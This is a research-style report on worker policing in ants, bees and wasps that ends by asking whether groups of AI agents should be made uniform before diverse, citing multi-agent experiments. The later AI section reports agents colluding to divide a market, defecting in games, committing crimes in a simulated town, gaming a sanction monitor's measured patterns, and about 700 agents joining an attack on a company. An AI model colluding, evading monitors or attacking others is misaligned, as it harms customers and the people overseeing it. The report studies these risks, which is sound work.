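Under a singly mated queen, workers prefer each other's sons to the queen's and have no reason, on relatedness alone, to interfere. Under a queen with ten mates, each worker still favours her own sons, but she gains by destroying other workers' eggs. Lower relatedness among workers thus leads them to defend the queen's monopoly on sons. The threshold is two effective mates, which a queen with four mates narrowly misses if one fathers 70 per cent of her daughters and the others 10 per cent each. Her workers' relatedness to nephews is then 0.255, slightly above their relatedness of 0.25 to brothers.

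A queen has a reason to police however often she has mated, because she is related to her sons by 0.5 and to her grandsons by only 0.25, as *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* points out. But she can police effectively only in a small nest. Ratnieks gives bumblebees and *Polistes* wasps as examples of species whose queens eat workers' eggs or attack the workers that lay them. One queen could not do this among the 50,000 workers of a large honeybee colony. Worker policing still works at that size because the number of potential police grows with the number of potential offenders.

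### The fate of worker-laid eggs in honeybees

In *Worker policing in the honeybee*, Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) tested the idea on a species whose queens mate with 10 to 20 males. They took queen-laid male eggs from ordinary colonies and worker-laid eggs from colonies without a queen. They moved both kinds into the cells in which honeybees raise males and placed the comb in another colony, out of its queen's reach. An hour later, workers had removed many of the worker-laid eggs and left the queen-laid ones. All 15 colonies tested discriminated against worker-laid eggs.

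Moving eggs for these experiments may have exaggerated how often workers kill queen-laid eggs by mistake. According to *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, workers in such experiments killed about 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen-laid ones. When researchers left queen-laid eggs where the queen had put them, workers removed only 9.6 per cent from male cells and 4.1 per cent from worker cells over two days. Queens refilled most of the emptied cells within three days, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the cells without a replacement egg, so policing does the colony little harm.

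Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how often workers lay eggs in an undisturbed colony, which the transfer experiments do not show. He used an enzyme that differed between queens and most of their workers. A newly laid egg contains its mother's form of the enzyme, so he could identify some eggs that the queen had not laid. He placed empty male comb in four colonies of 30,000 to 40,000 workers and collected the eggs after either two hours or a night. Workers laid at least 8 of the 413 eggs in the two-hour samples, but only 4 of the 1,549 in the overnight samples.

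The difference between the samples suggests that workers were removing these eggs quickly. To measure how quickly, Visscher put 92 worker-laid eggs into two of the colonies and counted those left every 15 minutes. Half disappeared in less than half an hour. He used this rate to estimate that workers lay about 7 per cent of all male eggs, though his data are compatible with anything from 4 to 14 per cent. Yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. That figure comes from an earlier experiment with colonies bred so that the queen's sons were all pale and any male of normal colour had to be a worker's.

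Visscher called the result a stalemate, because laying and egg removal both go on constantly. But he estimated that only about 0.01 per cent of workers lay, which is three or four bees in a colony of that size. He also dissected 3,176 workers from three other colonies, and none had a full-sized egg in her ovaries.

Policing may explain why so few workers try to lay. In the earlier invented example, a worker whose mother had mated with ten males needed to raise more than 3.3 sons for laying to benefit her more than helping. If other workers destroy 98 per cent of her eggs, she would have to lay about 165. Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers compared nine wasp species and the honeybee in 2006, and found that fewer workers lay in species where policing removes a larger share of their eggs. The comparison cannot establish that policing deters them, since workers may also find and destroy a larger share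 of eggs when there are few of them. But deterrence would explain how a colony with many fathers can be peaceful even though its workers would gain by laying if nobody stopped them.

### Two comparisons, two answers

If relatedness determines where policing evolves, workers should have few sons in species whose queens have more than two effective mates, and many sons in species whose queens have fewer. Hammond and Keller tested this in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004), using genetic data on the parentage of males from colonies with a queen in 16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps. For each species, they calculated how much more closely related workers were to each other's sons than to the queen's. They compared this with the share of males that were workers' sons, using independent contrasts to allow for shared ancestry among species.

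Workers did not produce a significantly larger share of the males in species where they were more closely related to each other's sons (P = 0.13), and the trend was slightly opposite to the prediction. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, but in 30 of these they still produced fewer than a tenth of the males. Differences between colonies of the same species mostly did not fit the prediction either. In three ant species, workers adjust the sex ratio according to how closely related they are, so they can evidently detect relatedness, but they do not use it to decide whose sons to raise.

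The test was better at explaining why workers have few sons under single mating than at measuring the effect of multiple mating, because only seven species were on the other side of the threshold. When Hammond and Keller divided species into those above and below it, they had only three independent contrasts, which could hardly have given a significant result.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks reached the opposite conclusion in a 2006 comparison of 109 species, according to the abstract that Ratnieks reproduces. Workers police in all 7 species in which they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of the 34 other species with behavioural data. Workers' sons make up an average of 0.14 per cent of males in 15 species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent in 75 species where they are not. Three of the species that Ratnieks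 lists as policing are honeybees, which probably inherited the behaviour from one ancestor, but Wenseleers and Ratnieks report that the correlations remain highly significant after correcting for shared ancestry.

The larger sample makes their result more convincing as a test of whether relatedness matters. But most of Hammond and Keller's puzzle remains unexplained, since queens still produce 86 per cent of the males in the species where workers should prefer each other's sons. Queens themselves police in about nine in ten of the species below the threshold, and in none of the four above it for which Wenseleers and Ratnieks had data.

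### Policing that saves work

Hammond and Keller propose that policing protects the colony's efficiency. A worker competing to lay eggs is not foraging or feeding larvae. If many workers lay, the colony may end up with more male larvae than it can feed, and workers may replace the queen's female eggs with male eggs by mistake. Policing could therefore benefit workers even when it replaces nephews with less closely related brothers.

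Policing can be favoured even if workers' egg-laying lowers the colony's output only slightly. Suppose a colony raises 100 new queens and 100 males, including 20 sons of workers. If the queen mated once, the brood is worth 102.5 units of relatedness to a worker who lays nothing, and policing that replaced all the nephews with brothers would reduce this to 100. Policing is therefore favoured if it raises the colony's output by more than 2.5 per cent. If the queen has ten mates, the brood is worth 53 without policing and 55 with it, so workers gain from policing as long as it reduces output by less than 3.6 per cent.

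On these figures the two explanations are compatible. Multiple mating alone makes policing worthwhile, and an efficiency gain of a few per cent can do the same when queens mate once. Hammond and Keller also say that relatedness and costs may act together.

Policing also occurs in the European hornet, *Vespa crabro*, whose queens mate only once. Workers destroy each other's eggs, and all the males are the queen's sons. Foster and Ratnieks (2001) proposed another reason for such cases in *The Effect of Sex-Allocation Biasing on the Evolution of Worker Policing*. Workers under a singly mated queen are three times as closely related to sisters as to brothers, so they also disagree with her about how many males to raise. Foster and Ratnieks argue that this conflict can favour suppressing workers' sons.

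Some ants do not fit either explanation well. In the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*, relatedness stays constant as a colony grows. Yet *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that only workers from large colonies destroy worker-laid eggs, although laying by workers would do the most harm in young colonies. Young colonies may not need policing, since their workers do not seem to lay.

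The red honey ant of Australia is an exception in the other direction. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* reports a colony where workers produced 12 of the 18 males, although the queen had an effective mating frequency of 3.53. At that frequency, a worker gains only about 0.05 in relatedness each time a brother replaces a nephew, roughly half as much as with ten mates. The nests also have many separate chambers where a worker could lay eggs unnoticed. But only two colonies in the study had produced males, and in the other one the queen produced them all.

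*Evolution of worker policing* (2016), which presents a genetic model, describes the precise conditions under which policing evolves as still unclear. The two-mate threshold is therefore a good guide to where policing is likely, but it doesn't rule out policing below two mates.

### Whether fixed castes required conflict reduction

Boomsma and Gawne argue that reducing conflict was not necessary for fixed castes to evolve. Under lifetime monogamy, a daughter's siblings are worth as much to her as her own offspring, so there was no conflict over helping for policing to resolve. Once workers could not mate, they also stopped competing to become queens, so Boomsma and Gawne consider the loss of mating ability itself a key mechanism for resolving conflict. They think worker policing mostly evolved later, when relatedness fell because queens mated with several males or colonies took in additional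 queens.

Boomsma and Gawne also distinguish conflict over how a colony obtains resources from conflict over how it uses them. Workers may disagree about which males to raise and how many, but all of them, half-sisters as well as full sisters, gain if the colony finds more food, keeps the nest at the right temperature and controls disease. A young colony also produces only workers at first, so it can grow before there are any males or new queens to disagree about. If they are right, shared interests hold a mixed colony together in most of its daily work, and policing deals with the small part of colony life where interests diverge.

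They nevertheless infer that the first colonies of ants, bees and wasps with fixed castes needed effective policing by the queen, which would have been possible because those colonies were small. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that conflict reduction was unnecessary, unless they mean only that conflict over sons did not affect whether workers lost the ability to mate.

Bourke disagrees about the period before workers lost the ability to breed as queens, when a worker could still replace her mother. The first colonies were small and a worker had a good chance of outliving the queen, so he expects workers to have kept the ability to mate until they had no realistic chance of replacing her. On this view, something had to reduce the conflict over replacement before a fixed caste could evolve. He notes that vespine wasp workers, like bumblebee workers, still have a spermatheca, which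 fits a gradual loss better than a sudden one. This is weak evidence, however, because an organ can persist long after it falls out of use.

Bourke also suspects that conflict over offspring affects the rest of colony life. Workers who expect to lay eggs later may do less work while the queen is alive. Some leave to lay male eggs in other colonies, and in some species workers kill their mother. He cites a study by Kevin Loope that linked queen killing in a social wasp to high relatedness among workers. The policing threshold may explain this link, since workers under a singly mated queen prefer each other's sons to hers and therefore lose less when she dies. Multiple mating may therefore have made queens safer in some colonies.

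Boomsma requires that helping be more advantageous than breeding for a great many generations without interruption. Bourke's most important argument is that weather and food supplies vary too much to guarantee this, but that the advantage of helping could have lasted even through poor years if reduced conflict and colony growth reinforced each other, as the size-complexity hypothesis holds. Reducing conflict would then have helped to fix the worker caste. Nobody has yet observed this feedback at the origin of a caste.

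Part of the disagreement is over what counts as the transition. Boomsma and Gawne consider it complete at the point of no return and treat any later policing as an elaboration. Bourke considers it complete only when the colony is as unified as it will ever be, so later policing is part of the transition.

### Policing before multiple mating

Hammond and Keller argue that, because workers police in both hornets and *Vespula* yellowjackets, the simplest history is that their common ancestor had worker policing too, and that *Dolichovespula* later lost or reduced it. Hughes and colleagues infer that this ancestor's queens mated with few males. If both are right, worker policing in these wasps is older than high polyandry, and multiple mating would have given workers an additional reason to police.

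Honeybees may have a different history. In some of their singly mated relatives among the bumblebees and stingless bees, workers commonly have sons, so honeybee policing could have evolved along with multiple mating or after it. But Hammond and Keller found that the queen produces all the males in most of the stingless bees they surveyed, and they did not know whether policing is the reason. Both comparisons tested whether policing and mating frequency are correlated, not which evolved first.

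Even where policing came early, it could not have had the same effect as a fixed worker caste. Destroying eggs stops a worker from having sons in her own nest, but it does not stop one who can mate from flying off to found another, or an unmated one from laying in a neighbour's nest. Most likely, therefore, shared interests under a singly mated queen came first, and workers then lost the chance to breed as queens, while queens did much of the early policing themselves. Policing by workers became widespread mostly later, and relatedness alone favoured it only after queens had more than two effective mates.

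## Whether groups of AI agents should become diverse only after they cohere

In social insects, families with many fathers became common only after workers had lost the ability to breed as queens. The same order might suit groups of AI agents, which are programs, usually running on large language models, that pursue a goal by taking actions over many steps. If the analogy holds, someone who needs a hundred agents should start with copies of one model and add models from different developers only once something keeps the group together.

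Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In ants, bees and wasps, high polyandry evolved only in lineages whose workers could no longer breed as queens.
2. It evolved in that order because a mixed family would have broken up while its workers could still do better elsewhere.
3. Groups of AI agents are similar, because mixing models weakens the agents' shared interest and the agents can pursue other interests outside the group.
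4. Designers should therefore bind agents to a group before they make it diverse.

This argument is this report's own inference from the insect findings, and nobody seems to have published it. The nearest published idea is in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), which applies the theory of major evolutionary transitions to AI. It describes groups in which selection favours cooperation, division of labour and the suppression of conflict, but it treats these as trends that reinforce one another and does not put uniformity before variety.

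In social insects, multiple mating came after workers lost the ability to breed as queens, apart from doubtful cases such as the *Pachycondyla* ants. The explanation that workers tolerated extra mates because they had no alternative is less secure, since extra mates may instead have become useful in large colonies. The claim that AI agents are similar is the weakest part of the argument.

### How well the parts match

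Relatedness is the hardest part of the insect comparison to match in AI agents. Shared genes make siblings alike and also give them a common interest. Shared weights, the numbers a model learns in training, make AI agents alike, but their instructions largely determine whether they work towards the same outcome. Two copies of one model can bargain against each other for a buyer and a seller, and two models from rival companies can work on the same project. When a queen takes a second mate, workers always become less related on average to the brood they raise, which may have delayed multiple mating in insects. That obstacle can be absent in AI agents, because adding a second model need not reduce their shared interest at all.

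Copies of a model do not cooperate simply because they are copies. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in every combination, including each model with itself, in games where every player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The newer models defected almost every time. Kin selection can lead a worker bee to help relatives she does not recognise, but nothing comparable happens between two copies of a model, so identical weights may just lead both to defect.

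Researchers can write relatedness into the agents' rewards instead. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives agents artificial genes and adds the other agents' rewards to each agent's own, with each added reward multiplied by the share of genes the two agents have in common. If cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 2, it raises the cooperator's total reward when more than half of their genes match, as Hamilton's rule requires. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines relatedness by the agents' tasks or goals, which is closer to what matters in a working group. Under such a definition, five agents from different developers could be as closely related as five copies of one model.

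In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to, for example in a market. High relatedness would reduce conflict, but it would not prevent miscoordination and might encourage collusion.

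An AI agent with no goal or resource outside its group, such as its own budget or account, is comparable to a worker that has lost totipotency, the ability to breed as a queen. The comparison is fair for incentives, because such an agent has nothing to gain by leaving. But an ant worker's body develops in a way that prevents her from mating, while an agent is confined by permissions that an operator can change or a software flaw can undo.

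As a source of variety, mixing models from different developers is fairly similar to multiple mating. It makes a group's skills and errors more varied, much as extra fathers make a colony's workers more varied.

Monitoring and sanctions correspond to policing. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition under which a sanction is enough to deter agents from colluding:

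p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that observable evidence triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. A sanction that costs an agent ten times what it gains from colluding is a deterrent even if only one offence in ten leads to it. Relatedness gives honeybee workers their reason to police, but it does not appear in this condition because a program that fines agents needs no such motive. A fine has the same effect on an agent's profits whether the group consists of copies or strangers.

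### Where the comparison fails

Each stage in the evolution of insect colonies had to be good enough for the colonies of the time to survive, so a mixed colony could not evolve in anticipation of a worker caste that did not exist yet. The order in which colonies changed reflects this constraint, which does not apply to designers of AI groups because they can choose the mix of models directly and introduce sanctions on the same day.

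AI agents also don't normally compete to reproduce, so an agent that helps another loses no offspring, and Hamilton's threshold doesn't apply. Kin selection does appear when researchers add reproduction. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), artificial agents that reproduced in a simulated environment evolved to feed their kin. The researchers had built in only the agents' ability to tell adults, infants and their own offspring apart. A looser kind of selection acts on commercial models, because users copy and deploy the ones that perform well. This could favour models that exploit others, but it acts on whole models, not on one agent's descendants.

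Agents that lose their independence in a group can easily regain it, since an operator can redeploy the same model alone with new permissions. Training can be equally flexible. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm that repeatedly measures how much agents differ, groups similar ones together, and splits or merges the networks that control them. Ant workers, however, seem to have only rarely regained the ability to mate. Because designers can undo a bad mix of agents, they have less reason to wait for a group to cohere before making it diverse. They also have less reason to assume that a group, once bound together, will stay that way.

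The most serious difference is that a colony serves nobody outside itself, whereas people deploy AI agents for their own purposes. Agents can cohere without being loyal to those people. According to METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation cooperated, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

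Uniform groups may be especially good at acting together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes copies of a single agent as the extreme case of a group with coordinated goals, and notes that AI agents can exchange information much faster than members of human organisations. If agents might work against their users, designers could have a reason to mix models before the group coheres to limit the danger, which would reverse the advice drawn from insects.

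### The same agents with and without enforcement

Two experiments published in 2026 ran the same mixture of models with and without rules that change what agents gain. Tewolde and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to earn as many points as possible for itself. The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. The researchers ran every combination three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

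Players kept all their original options under every rule. Under one rule, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time. Under another, players changed partners and saw a record of how each new partner had behaved. Other rules let players hand their decision to a third party whose plan was public, or agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. The scores below run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates.

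| Rule | Average score, all models equally common | Average score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners, with a record that includes partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Changing partners, with a record of the partner only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Third party decides | 0.70 | 1.00 |
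| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column simulates a population in which users switch to models that earn more. Without rules, this switching removed the more cooperative models and made the outcome worse. With repeated rounds, a third party or contracts, cooperation became almost complete. But the population did not always stay diverse. In one public goods example with contracts, three of the six models eventually lost out to the others.

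These mixed populations cooperated without first being uniform. Their agents could still defect, so the rules resemble policing more than the loss of totipotency. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation is a stable outcome for rational players under most of these rules, but universal defection remains stable too. The experiment pooled mixed and identical pairings, so the averages do not show whether mixed groups needed the rules more.

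Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reported results separately for three pairs of agents that used the same model and three that combined models from different companies. The two agents in each pair ran competing firms that sold the same two products, and chose how much of each to supply in every round. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm specialising in one product. Each pair ran 15 times without governance, 15 times with a written prohibition in the instructions, and 15 times with automatic monitoring and sanctions. Sanctions began with a warning, rose to fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and ended in temporary exclusion from the market. Firms that changed their behaviour could return to good standing.

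The table gives the average collusion score, from 0 for no evidence to 4 for severe.

| Pairing | No governance | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model twice (three pairings) | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Two different models (three pairings) | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

Mixing models made little difference in any condition, but enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of ungoverned runs, 44 per cent with the written prohibition and 6 per cent with sanctions. Shared instructions alone therefore did little to control these agents, and when both firms used GPT-5 Mini, there was more collusion with the prohibition than without it.

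The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The monitor based its sanctions partly on market concentration and specialisation, and the collusion score uses the same two measures. Firms could have learned to avoid the measured patterns while restricting supply in other ways. Profits also fell by about 16 per cent, but the fines account for part of that drop. The sanctions did not work mainly as a threat, since 81 of the 90 governed runs received at least one and the average was nearly five fines per run. In honeybee colonies, by contrast, few workers try to lay eggs.

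The role of cohesion in this experiment is also the opposite of its role in the insect argument. The firms were already cooperating with each other, and enforcement protected their customers by reducing that cooperation.

Sanctions do not always help. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had groups of four agents play ten rounds of a public goods game, with and without a stage in which they could pay to punish one another. Punishment sustains cooperation in human groups, but it produced no gain among the agents at any model size tested. The model with 32 billion parameters punished low contributors, while some others punished antisocially from the start. The results may differ from those of the market experiment because a fixed program applied published rules there, while these agents chose their own targets and had nothing like the interest that honeybee workers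 have in removing each other's eggs.

Written rules were also too weak to prevent crime in *Emergence World*, a simulation by the AI company Emergence AI. It put ten agents in each of five simulated towns, with the same roles and prohibitions on theft, violence and arson. Four towns ran on one model each and the fifth on a mixture. In the 15-day run that the company reports, agents in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town committed no crimes and all survived. In the mixed town, agents committed 352 crimes and seven of the ten died. Claude agents committed some of those crimes, although they committed none in the all-Claude town.

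The other uniform towns also did badly, which weakens the apparent support for uniformity. The Gemini 3 Flash town had 683 crimes, the Grok 4.1 Fast town had 183 in about four days before it collapsed, and all the agents in the GPT-5-mini town died within a week. Uniformity seems to have made each town depend entirely on the tendencies of one model. The figures come from a single run, and the company does not make causal claims from them, though it reports that other runs followed the same general pattern. It also did not compare towns with and without enforcement. The change in the Claude agents fits Anderson's broader warning in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the safety of individual agents often does not carry over to the group.

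### Nobody seems to have tested the order

None of these experiments varied the order in which agents became bound together and diverse. A direct test would bring several groups to the same mixture of models and the same sanctions by different routes. One group would start with both, another would start as copies of one model under sanctions and become mixed later, and a third would start mixed and receive the sanctions later. If the order matters, the groups should still differ some time after their membership and rules have become identical.

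*Reading the Room* (2026) comes close to the proposed sequence because a new agent joins a community that already has norms. A separate component edits the agent's proposed output to follow those norms. The paper offers a way to fit newcomers in, but it does not compare established communities with ones that were mixed from the beginning.

Some evidence on timing comes from *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), which trained two agents to answer questions together, one searching for information and the other writing the answer. In one version the agents shared trainable weights, and in the other each had its own. The shared version was slightly ahead early in training, perhaps because what one agent learned also helped the other. The separate version then overtook it, and its lead kept growing as the roles became more specialised.

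The experiment did not include a team that switched from shared to separate weights, though this result could suggest doing so. The agents with separate weights had them from the start and still finished ahead, so waiting was not necessary. Both agents also began from the same base model and worked on the same task, so the comparison is more relevant to the division of labour than to conflict between members.

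### The case for mixing models from the start

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Ten copies that agree on an answer may therefore provide little more evidence than one. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures this with an effective team size, which corrects the number of agents for how similar their answers are. The idea resembles a queen's effective mating frequency. In the simplest case, if the answers of any two agents have a correlation c, a team of N agents is worth

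N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

independent agents. However large the team becomes, its effective size cannot exceed 1/c. At a correlation of 0.85, ten agents are worth about 1.16 independent ones, and a thousand are worth hardly more.

Mixed teams had a higher limit on all three sets of test questions. The limit rose from 1.18 to 1.86 independent agents on general knowledge, from 1.74 to 2.85 on mathematical word problems, and from 1.24 to 1.80 on graduate-level science. These are useful gains, but even a mixed team of unlimited size was worth fewer than three independent agents. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that diverse teams of 2 to 16 agents consistently outperformed larger numbers of identical agents when both used the same number of model calls.

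Mixing developers does not remove shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one public leaderboard and 60 per cent on another, at least about twice the expected rate. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points after accounting for other similarities. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar tendency in a small test, where four models from two companies all got the same 6 of 46 science questions wrong, but the evidence that they favoured the same wrong answers was not statistically significant.

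Agents that share a weakness can all fail at once, and Hammond and colleagues list homogeneity and correlated failures among the risks of networks of agents. Designers who start with copies of one agent accept this risk until the agents diversify. If they also judge the group's reliability during that stage, they may take agreement as a sign of reliability when the agents are making the same errors.

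Mixed teams also work without a uniform stage when the agents have a common task and a way to share results. *AgentFugue* (2026) connected agents to a shared store of notes. This helped both uniform and mixed teams, but the mixed teams used the store several times as much, and a smaller mixed team did as well as the largest uniform one. The weaker models gained most. The result shows that variety can be useful from the start, but because these agents had no reason to work against each other, it does not show that variety is safe among agents with conflicting goals.

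Agents in a group can also differ in their goals. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated populations of agents that drew on a common resource. Groups in which every agent had altruistic instructions lasted longer than half-selfish groups when the resource grew slowly, but the mixed groups did better when it grew quickly. Whether mixing goals helps a group may thus depend more on how much loss the group can withstand than on how long it has existed.

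### Which version of the advice the insects support

The insect evidence gives little support to the strong version of the advice, that designers should start with copies of one model and add others only once the group is stable. Insect workers that could still breed had a reason to leave a mixed family, but agents with no offspring and a shared task have no such reason. Waiting would also delay the benefits of variety, which appear in teams far smaller than any honeybee colony.

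It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, before relying on a mixed group whose members could gain by working against it, a designer should make sure that something removes or outweighs that gain. A group can meet this condition on its first day. The 2008 insect comparison is consistent with the condition, but supports it only if workers' alternatives to helping held polyandry back. If extra mates instead became useful as colonies grew, the lesson would be to mix models once the group is large enough to benefit, and even teams of a few agents already benefit.

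For AI agents, the weaker advice therefore rests mainly on the experiments with contracts, third parties and sanctions. These experiments suggest that it should cover uniform groups too, because copies of one model also defected against each other and colluded. Unlike in a colony, whatever binds the agents together must also be accountable to the people they serve.
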